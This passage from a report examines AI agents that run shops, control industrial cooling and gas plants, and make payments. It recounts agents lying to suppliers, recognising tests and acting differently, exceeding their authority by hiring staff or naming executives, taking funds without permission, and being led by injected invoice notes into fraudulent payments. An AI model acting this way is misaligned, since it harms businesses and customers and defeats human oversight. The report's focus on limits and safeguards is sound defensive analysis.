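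The benchmark probably encourages some of this dishonesty, because its instructions tell the model that it will be judged solely on its final balance. But real managers have profit targets too, and GPT-6 Astra scored high without ever lying. A delegator who looked only at the bank balance couldn't tell whether the business was run honestly. In a real company, dishonesty might first come to light months later, through a lawsuit or a supplier's refusal to deliver.

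The most capable models don't necessarily do best. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

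### What running a firm adds to completing tasks

Fable 5.2 did far better on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index gives agents real projects that freelancers have been paid for, such as design or data work, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, although it had led Vending-Bench in September.

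This is a very large improvement in a year, but only at completing projects that come with a written brief and the files the freelancer needed. The agent doesn't have to find the client, negotiate the fee or decide whether the project is worth doing. The index also doesn't measure the consequences of a bad result, or whether the agent can tell which of its results are bad. A firm that sent out ten such projects could expect about four good results, and would need someone to identify them.

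A shopkeeper wants to please customers, make a profit and treat suppliers honestly, but these goals often conflict. Claudius gave up too much profit to please its customers, and some models in Vending-Bench acted dishonestly to make more profit. Telling an agent to give one goal more weight can easily make it do worse on the others.

A business also has to deal with people who try to take advantage of it. In Project Vend's second phase, one employee told Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organizers had to take back control. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop in their own newsroom,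 the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. An agent that handles ordinary customers well may still fail badly with the few who try to cheat it, who are likely to try again.

Some promises create obligations to outsiders, and in two cases somebody happened to notice the problem in time. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

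Errors in business can go unnoticed for weeks while the losses grow. Suppose an agent misreads a jacket's wholesale price as $40 when it is $80, and takes orders at $60. It takes ten orders a day until the supplier's invoice arrives three weeks later. By then the firm has 210 orders to fill at a loss of $20 each, or $4,200 in total. If the agent had checked the price again after the first order, the firm would have lost $20.

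### How someone can misuse a purchasing agent

Project Vend's customers had no authority to set prices, but they could talk to the agent that set them. In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, which was allowed to write to a protected billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

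*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from government cybersecurity agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent with too much access. To see how an attacker could exploit that access, suppose a manufacturer's agent reads invoices, updates suppliers' bank details and pays bills from an account holding $2 million. A clerk at the company is allowed to submit invoices but not to approve payments.

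1. The clerk submits an invoice for $400,000 with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has already approved payment.
2. The agent reads the note as part of its normal work. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction.
3. The agent changes the bank details and orders the payment.
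4. The payment system checks whether the agent is allowed to pay. It is, so the money goes to the clerk's account, and the log shows an ordinary payment by the agent.

The clerk never stole a password or broke into anything. Every system checked the agent's permission when it should have checked the clerk's.

Least privilege limits what the trick can achieve. The manufacturer could let the agent prepare payments but not change bank details. Someone in finance would confirm any change by calling the supplier on a known number. The manufacturer could also restrict payments to approved accounts, with a cap of $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. The payment system could require approval from a person with the authority to spend the money, and check that approval itself instead of relying on the agent to report it. The new account, the amount and the missing approval would then each be enough to block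 the clerk's invoice.

These limits don't make the agent harder to fool. A dishonest supplier with an approved account could still overcharge by small amounts, and if approvals were faulty too, the firm could lose up to $20,000 a day until someone noticed, though that is still far less than $2 million. Each limit also sends some legitimate purchases to a person, so a firm that sets the limits too low will save little by using an agent.

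### When an agent's promises bind the company

Technical limits can stop an agent's payment, but its promise to a customer takes effect as soon as the customer relies on it. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

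The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on them. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

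Contract law covered automated agreements long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. In 2024 the United Nations' commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

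Cases are harder when an agent makes an agreement that the company never wanted. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. Since the programs only followed fixed rules, the majority asked what their programmer had known and intended when writing them. That test is a poor fit for a language model because nobody writes its individual answers in advance. A court could instead ask whether the customer should have realized that the offer was a mistake. A customer offered a 25% discount would probably have a good case for keeping it, but one who talks an agent into selling a car for a dollar probably would not.

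Legislatures have started to rule out Air Canada's argument. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. Neither law covers when an agent's offer becomes a contract, and separate rules cover liability for mistaken payments.

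A company's private instructions to its agent may not protect it either. Under ordinary agency law, which courts might apply by analogy, a business can be bound by an employee who exceeds secret limits if it led outsiders to believe the employee had the authority. Claudius offered a security job to a colleague who knew about the experiment, but a stranger who answered one of Luna's job advertisements would have had much better reason to think the offer was real. A firm that wants to limit its agent's promises should therefore tell customers the limits, for example that any discount above 20% needs written confirmation from a person, and have the checkout system refuse anything larger.

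## Industrial plant and power: letting AI control physical equipment

An AI's instruction to industrial equipment can burst a pipe or release a toxic gas, and nobody can take it back afterwards, whereas a shop can compensate a customer for its agent's mistake. Companies have nevertheless let AI adjust some industrial equipment for years. Most of these systems are specialised programs, rather than language models, that read a fixed set of sensors and adjust a fixed set of controls. They are part of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing.

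### From advice to control at Google

Google's data centres need pumps, chillers and cooling towers to keep their servers from overheating. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tried a system that recommended settings for this equipment, while operators decided whether to use them. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) reported that the system saved up to 40% of the energy used for cooling. They put the saving at 15% of overhead, which is all the electricity that doesn't go to the computing equipment. The saving as a share of the site's total electricity was much smaller. If a data centre uses 12 units of electricity on overhead for every 100 on computing, saving 15% of the overhead saves 1.8 units, or about 1.6% of the total.

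Operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google therefore let the system change the settings itself at several data centres, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a loop that ran every five minutes:

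1. The system took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors and sent it to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded combinations whose effects it was unsure of, and those that broke safety limits the operators had set.
4. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre.
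5. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.
6. If the AI broke a safety limit, or an operator wanted to take over, control passed smoothly back to the ordinary automation.

The local check would still work if the AI made a bad prediction. The fallback worked because Google had kept its old rules, which could cool the servers without the AI.

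Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Google compared the sites with their own past performance, not with similar sites running without AI at the same time, so the weather or other changes may account for some of the improvement. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. These results are now eight years old.

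The system sometimes surprised its operators, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual. They could tolerate such surprises because the limits still applied and thermometers would soon show if the servers were getting too hot.

### A fairer test in two buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar controller more rigorously. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which provides building management systems, at a university campus and a building containing shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

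The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but they come from a much better comparison. They may understate what an average building would save, because Trane had tuned its rules before the trial. The AI's advantage shrank in hot weather, perhaps because equipment running near full capacity leaves it fewer choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the results as two field experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

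Every five minutes, this controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water. It started with about 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 fixed limits on the settings. A group of neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use, along with 24 other quantities that had limits of their own. When the networks disagreed, the controller treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept a combination only if, for every one of those quantities:

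predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

The number α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose water must stay below 50°F, the prediction is 48°F, the uncertainty is 1.5°F and α is 2. The prediction plus α times the uncertainty is 51°F, so the controller rejects the combination even though the prediction is within the limit. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried a less certain one to learn from the result. The building's own control system could still change the settings before they reached the equipment.

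The controller was guaranteed to obey the 59 limits on its settings, but whether it obeyed the other 24 depended on its predictions being right. In practice, it satisfied those 24 about as often as Trane's rules did. Writing the limits was difficult. A facility manager could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation but couldn't list every such situation in advance, so this kind of controller can still do damage in ways that nobody thought to forbid. Some limits also conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted setting.

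### Where AI controls equipment now

During 2024, a commercial data centre in China let an AI controller run four of the 11 cooling units in a server room, then six, then all of them (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Over more than 2,000 hours, it made cooling 14–21% more efficient than the ordinary controllers did and never broke a temperature limit. This is a good result for a cooling system, but 2,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate the failure rates that safety standards require. On a small test rig, two other AI controllers saved energy partly by letting the air reaching the servers get too warm.

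Gas processing is much more dangerous. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a chemical solution to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas, from natural gas. Yokogawa first trained the agents in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, and then extended their control of the real plant in three phases.

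According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the AI agents run on top of the plant's existing safety functions, which stayed fully intact. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the plant initially used 10–15% less steam and chemical solution and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. These are the companies' own figures, from before they had finished evaluating the system.

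AI control of data-centre cooling is now sold commercially. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, runs Phaidra, which sells AI agents for data centres. In March 2026, with the chip designer NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, Phaidra announced a method for managing liquid cooling.

### Forecasts and advice are not control

Many reports of AI "running" infrastructure are actually about forecasts or advice. An operator can notice a wrong forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand before acting on it, but if a model controls a valve, its mistake moves the valve directly. This difference doesn't depend on the type of model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning because the system may have relied on predictions instead, but it changed the settings either way.

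Good forecasts don't guarantee good control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) points out that research on forecasting rarely measures how much energy the forecasts save. More seriously, Luo and colleagues found that their models often predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings completely, because the old rules had hardly ever varied them. Such a model can't show how to reduce energy use. The researchers caught this by using the models to predict the effect of moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predictions with what engineers expected.

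Simulation results need similar care. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes Penn State software that trains an agent in a virtual data centre. The 25% is an estimate of what the software could save, which is weaker evidence than a smaller saving measured in a real building.

In power and water, AI seems to be used much more for prediction than for control. Most of the examples in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, involve spotting early signs of a fault, predicting when a machine needs maintenance or recommending an action to an operator. Some grid equipment includes models that predict changes in the grid's frequency. The closest example to control is a small model inside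 a local controller that balances loads or keeps equipment in a known safe state. France's grid operator, RTE, has held competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated power network running. The public evidence for direct AI control is therefore much stronger for cooling than for grids or water.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in layers from the physical equipment up to the company's offices. The AI uses in this table come from CISA, and the waterworks is an illustration.

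| Level | What it contains | At a waterworks | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Pumps, valves and pressure sensors | Sensors supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A controller that keeps the pressure steady | Small models detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Screens for watching one treatment line | Models warn of equipment faults |
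| 3 | Supervision of the site | Records and scheduling for the whole works | Models predict maintenance and advise operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, planning and email | Language models and agents help with office work and data analysis |

An instruction can pass through several layers before any equipment acts on it. In the Trane trial, the AI set targets such as a water temperature, and simpler controllers on the equipment worked to reach them. Language models are usually kept to levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse data exported from the plant.

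Dangerous plants also have an independent safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. If the pressure in a tank passes a set limit, this system might close the inlet and open a vent, regardless of the ordinary controller's commands. It brings the plant to a safe state, which depends on the process. For a furnace, this usually means cutting off the fuel. A data centre would overheat if its cooling stopped, so Google's system fell back to the ordinary automation instead.

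### How rarely a safety system may fail

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each safety function gets a level based on how much it must reduce risk. The standard limits dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to do its job. It doesn't count needless shutdowns as dangerous failures, though they can be expensive.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure every | Chance of failing when needed |
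|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11–114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114–1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140–11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400–114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly rates apply to functions that run continuously or that the plant needs more than once a year. For functions needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses the chance of failure in the last column.

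These requirements don't apply to the ordinary controller. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, forbids designers from assuming that an ordinary control system will cause a dangerous situation less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A plant can therefore use an AI controller that nobody fully understands, as long as a simpler and more reliable system backs it up.

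But the controller's reliability still matters. Suppose it pushes a tank's pressure too high once every ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 200. An accident should then happen about once every 2,000 years. If a new AI controller saves energy by running closer to the limits and causes high pressure once a year, an accident should happen about once every 200 years, even though the safety system is unchanged.

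The calculation assumes that one fault can't disable both systems. A controller and a safety system that share a faulty pressure sensor could both miss the danger. Attackers can also break the separation between the two systems. In 2017, intruders installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They were discovered only because the controllers shut the plant down. An AI agent with access to the computer that programs the safety controllers could do similar damage by mistake.

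### What the security agencies advise

The nine agencies behind the December 2025 principles come from seven countries. They warn that language models can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that such AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their other advice covers AI more generally:

- Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job.
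- They should test the AI away from the live plant, then on realistic equipment, and only then in production.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it takes effect.
- Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to do so.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to its systems. This works for forecasting, but a cloud controller like Google's has to send instructions back. The agencies recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial plants. In the meantime, operators can learn to check the AI's output against another sensor or their own senses. All of this advice is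 voluntary.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guide that warned about a procurement agent with too much access, is stricter. Six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published it in May 2026, and it mainly concerns agents built on language models. The agencies recommend using these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to critical systems. They say an organisation should give an agent little authority at first, widen it gradually while continuing to test the agent, and reduce it after failures. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, the agencies recommend putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

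The May guide covers ordinary office and business computing, and refers readers to the December principles for industrial plants. It therefore doesn't forbid controllers like the ones at Google and Fadhili. But a utility's office network may give access to its plant, so an agent that only answers email could still affect the plant. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly support essential work in critical infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with using them only for low-risk tasks.

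### Does the advice hold up?

The usual arguments for delegating control to AI are that people are too slow, the plant is too complex for fixed rules, and skilled operators are scarce.

The Trane controller made 288 decisions a day, each with 12 settings. A person who had to approve every setting would have 3,456 to check each day and would probably stop reading them. Google's operators had already found it too much work to carry out the AI's advice by hand. For routine cooling, it makes more sense for people to approve the limits and supervise the results, so the agencies are right to recommend limiting, rather than banning, AI control without a human in the loop.

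Speed is a much weaker argument for using language models, because a model would take longer to write a sentence than a protective relay on a power grid takes to cut off a faulty line. The relay can act in a fraction of a second, using fixed logic that engineers can test.

The argument from complexity has better evidence. Evans and Gao argued that nobody could write rules for every combination of weather, equipment and demand, and the Trane trial showed that a learned controller can beat carefully tuned rules. But the savings limit how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a plant spends $1 million a year on chiller electricity and saves 9–13% of it, or $90,000–130,000. If a serious accident would cost $5 million, the plant breaks even only if the AI causes no more than about one every 40 to 55 years. The AI might meet that limit when the accident would be an overheated server room. If the accident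 could kill someone, the owner shouldn't treat the electricity savings as adequate compensation.

There is less evidence that operators are scarce. A headline on Phaidra's *News & announcements* page in August 2026 linked its partnership with the builder InfraPartners to a shortage of skilled labour in data-centre construction. Phaidra sells the automation, so it has an interest in this argument, and a shortage of builders doesn't show a shortage of plant operators. Even where operators are scarce, somebody must be able to take over when the AI fails, and operators who rarely run the plant by hand may lose the skill.

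### A bounded controller and a general agent

A hospital that wants to spend less on cooling could install a controller like the one in the Trane trial, which receives 50 measurements and returns 12 settings. Engineers can test the highest and lowest value of each setting before handing over control, but not every combination. The controller might return poor settings, but it can't send an email, rewrite its limits or turn off an alarm.

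Alternatively, the hospital could give a language-model agent an engineer's login and tell it to reduce cooling costs. The agent could change the same 12 settings, but it could also edit the control program, raise the temperature at which an alarm sounds or create another agent to do part of the work. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The hospital's agent might similarly raise the alarm temperature to avoid expensive responses. It might also follow a malicious instruction in a maintenance note. Testing the agent once would prove little, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

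A written instruction to leave the alarms alone would not be enough, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. The hospital could instead let the agent read plant data and propose values for the 12 settings, with no access to the alarms, the limits or the safety system. The building's control system would check the agent's proposals the same way it checks those from the specialised controller. The agent could then change the equipment only in ways the controller already can, though it might choose worse settings.

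The hospital might do better to use the two for different jobs. Phaidra, the company Singh and Levstik (2026) represent in their talk *Semantic Blindness*, already does so. It offers a language-model assistant for finding and troubleshooting faults, and separate specialised agents for optimising equipment. The assistant could still cause harm if it identified the wrong pump as faulty and an engineer shut that pump down, so the engineer would need to check another sensor first.

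## Payments: giving an agent authority over money

Some limits are easier to enforce on payments than on machinery. A bank's software can check the amount, currency and receiving account of every payment before sending it. But a payment for the wrong thing can pass all these checks, and once the money is in someone else's account, getting it back usually depends on the recipient's cooperation or a court.

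### A currency deal between two agents

In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, announced that their AI agents had completed currency deals without anyone directing them. Singh, in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals*, reported that the deals were simulated and that no real money moved. According to iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas*, the trial imitated a global company with subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt. It worked as follows:

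1. Hyundai Card's agent watched the Frankfurt subsidiary's euro account. If the balance fell below €4.5 million, the agent had to top it up with pounds from London.
2. The agent checked both subsidiaries' balances and asked three banks for exchange rates. One was represented by an agent from Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain payment platform, and the other two were simulated.
3. It chose the best offer, for up to €800,000, and instructed the Kinexys agent to convert and transfer the money.
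4. The Kinexys agent checked who was asking and whether that agent had the authority to make the request.
5. If the request was within the agreed limits, it went through automatically. If not, the system rejected it or referred it to a person.

In the demonstration, the system blocked one deal because it would have left too few pounds in the London account.

Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys described this approach as drawing "a box around the agent", according to CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. For example, if an agent may spend up to $5 million, the payment system refuses anything larger. This is much stronger than the written rules that failed to stop the agent at PocketOS, because the limit applies whatever the agent decides. An agent with direct access to money may not respect such a limit by itself. CryptoPotato also mentions an OpenAI research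 model that took funds from a developer's wallet without permission, though on a test network.

The trial was a fairly easy test of the agents' judgement. A fixed rule can already top up an account. J.P. Morgan describes how BMW used preset instructions on the same platform to check balances, exchange euros for dollars and move money between Frankfurt and New York. Picking the cheapest of three quotes also takes little judgement. The identity and authority checks were more interesting, but Kinexys had built the agents for both companies, so the trial showed little about how the bank would handle an agent that a stranger had built badly or built to cheat.

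A single deal also shows why the limits matter. If the best quote for €800,000 is 0.1% cheaper than the next one, comparing quotes saves about €800. If the agent sent the whole amount to a fraudster once, the loss would cancel out the savings from a thousand such deals.

JPMorgan and Hyundai Card plan a second phase for the first half of 2027, in which several agents would negotiate with one another, reach agreements and make payments. JPMorgan has given no date for selling the technology. Negotiation will be much harder to supervise, because a bad price can be well within the spending limit. Some models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers about competing offers, and two companies' agents could do the same to each other. Ollie Harris, who runs Kinexys, has warned that an agent can make a wrong decision without realising it might be wrong. Toh told CNBC that the technology is a smaller hurdle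 than accountability and the risk of letting agents move money without direct human oversight.

### Why the same bank blocks customers' agents

On October 13, 2026, a month before the trial was announced, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents act in its retail customers' accounts. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and a text-based assistant called Instinct had become popular that autumn for jobs like cancelling subscriptions and shopping. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," Dimon said, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

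The Paypers reports that under the ban, an agent can still read information such as a balance if the customer connects it through an approved data service like Plaid, but it can't send money or pay bills. In November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reported that JPMorgan was also blocking agents that shop with a customer's card number.

The law firm Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* compares the different policies that other banks chose. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its banking platforms, though agents do use its credit cards. The broker Charles Schwab said it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorized agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo allows outside agents but makes customers responsible for whatever the agents do.

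Security is a good reason to treat the two kinds of agent differently. The bank's systems can't distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer. The agent can do everything the customer can, with the same spending limit and no separate record of its actions. It also defeats the purpose of a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions from a fraudster, it could become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority, with access to the customer's whole account. The bank didn't choose the model, can't test it and may not learn that its developer has replaced it with a new one.

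The Hyundai Card agent also acted for a customer, but it had its own identity and a short list of permitted actions. So JPMorgan probably objects more to how an agent gets access than to who owns it. The bank says it wants to offer secure connections for agents eventually, and Schwab is developing connections that would give agents information but not let them move money.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year and could earn $400 at 4%. An agent that moved the money automatically would do what many customers want, at the bank's expense. Hunton cites one estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own tool for forecasting customers' cash flow and moving their money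 to earn more. It might well be safer than an outside agent, but the bank would decide which accounts to include.

### The technology firms' reply

Technology firms answer that customers want agents to shop for them and that safe methods already exist. In Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, said banks could delay agent shopping for a year or two but couldn't stop it. Executives at other large banks told reporters that identifying and blocking agents was difficult or impossible. If they are right, a ban may mostly stop the agents that identify themselves as agents.

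The firms also have ways to avoid sharing a password or card number. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent tell a company it is acting for a customer. Stripe, a payments company, gives an agent a single-use virtual card, so a thief can't reuse the number. Merchants complain that these cards count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. Mastercard announced a program in 2025 that registers agents and gives them a token in place of the real card number, according to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*. Customers can set a spending limit and choose which kinds of purchase to allow.

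These methods answer the objection about passwords well, but they don't stop an agent from making a poor choice within its limits. They also don't settle whether banks must give agents access at all. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with services that customers authorize. Banks sued, a court blocked enforcement, and the bureau is now rewriting the rule. The new version could determine whether an agent counts as a customer's representative and whether the bank can charge for access.

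### How a signed instruction works

If an agent buys something the customer didn't want, the shop and the bank need to know what the customer asked for. Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard developed with Google and announced in 2026, is meant to provide a record that all of them can check. It relies on digital signatures. The customer's phone signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed.

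Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for no more than $150:

1. The card issuer vouches that a particular key belongs to the customer.
2. The customer approves the instruction, and the phone signs it along with the price limit and the identity of the agent that may use it.
3. The agent finds a pair for $139 and signs the details of that purchase with its own key.
4. The shop and the payment network check that the signatures match and that the purchase is within the limits. Each needs to see only its own part, so the bank doesn't have to learn the shoe size.

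The customer can also wait until the agent has found the shoes, then sign that exact purchase. This gives stronger proof of what the customer wanted, but they have to be available to approve it.

The record proves that the customer's key approved these limits, that nobody altered them afterwards and that a particular agent made the purchase. If the agent had spent $180, anyone could see that it had broken the limit. The record doesn't prove that the customer understood what they were approving, or that nobody else was using the phone.

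The customer's signature is also little help if the agent buys the wrong shoes for $139. A computer can check the size and price but not whether the shoes suit someone with bad knees who runs on gravel. Adding more conditions would help, but customers who have to specify everything might as well choose the shoes themselves. The signature could even hurt the customer in a dispute, because the shop can show that the purchase met every signed condition.

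### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

In the United States, who bears the loss from a payment depends largely on whether the customer authorized it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers' bank accounts, a customer whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if they wait longer. They can lose more if they fail to report unauthorized payments within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them.

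The protection is much weaker when the customer has given someone access. If a woman lends her brother her card to withdraw $100 and he takes $500, she is liable for everything he withdraws before she tells the bank that he is no longer authorized. By analogy, a customer whose AI agent pays $1,200 on a $120 electricity bill would probably have to recover the difference from the electricity company. But whether an AI agent counts as a person for this purpose is unsettled, and Hunton reports that regulators have said the law may need clarifying.

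Banks are trying to settle the question in their contracts. From January 2027, Chase's terms will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorized everything it does. Wells Fargo adopted a similar rule in November 2026 and also denies any duty to monitor agents. The Act limits these clauses because consumers can't sign away its protections. A court might still rely on them to find that a customer who handed over a password authorized the agent's mistakes.

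Credit cards give more protection against dishonest merchants. A cardholder can dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to deliver. But if an agent orders the wrong shoes and the shop sends them, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the customer must rely on its returns policy. British customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which would cover the shoes but not a hotel room booked for the wrong night.

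British banks must generally refund payments the customer didn't authorize, minus up to £35, unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. It is unclear how these rules apply if the fraudster tricks the customer's agent instead. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for clear liability in cases of fraud or error, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*.

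Businesses have less protection and rely more on what they agree with their bank. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a company generally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. If a company's own agent made a foolish but permitted currency deal, the company would almost certainly bear the loss. The bank would have a much weaker case if its system had let through an order above the agreed limit. The Hyundai Card trial didn't test any of this because it used no real money.

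The customer might also have a claim against the agent's developer, though the developer's terms may limit it. In October 2026 four British regulators said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). That principle is fairly simple to apply when a bank deploys the agent, but harder when a customer uses a technology company's agent to buy from a shop with a bank's card, because at least three companies can blame one another.

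### How far British firms have gone

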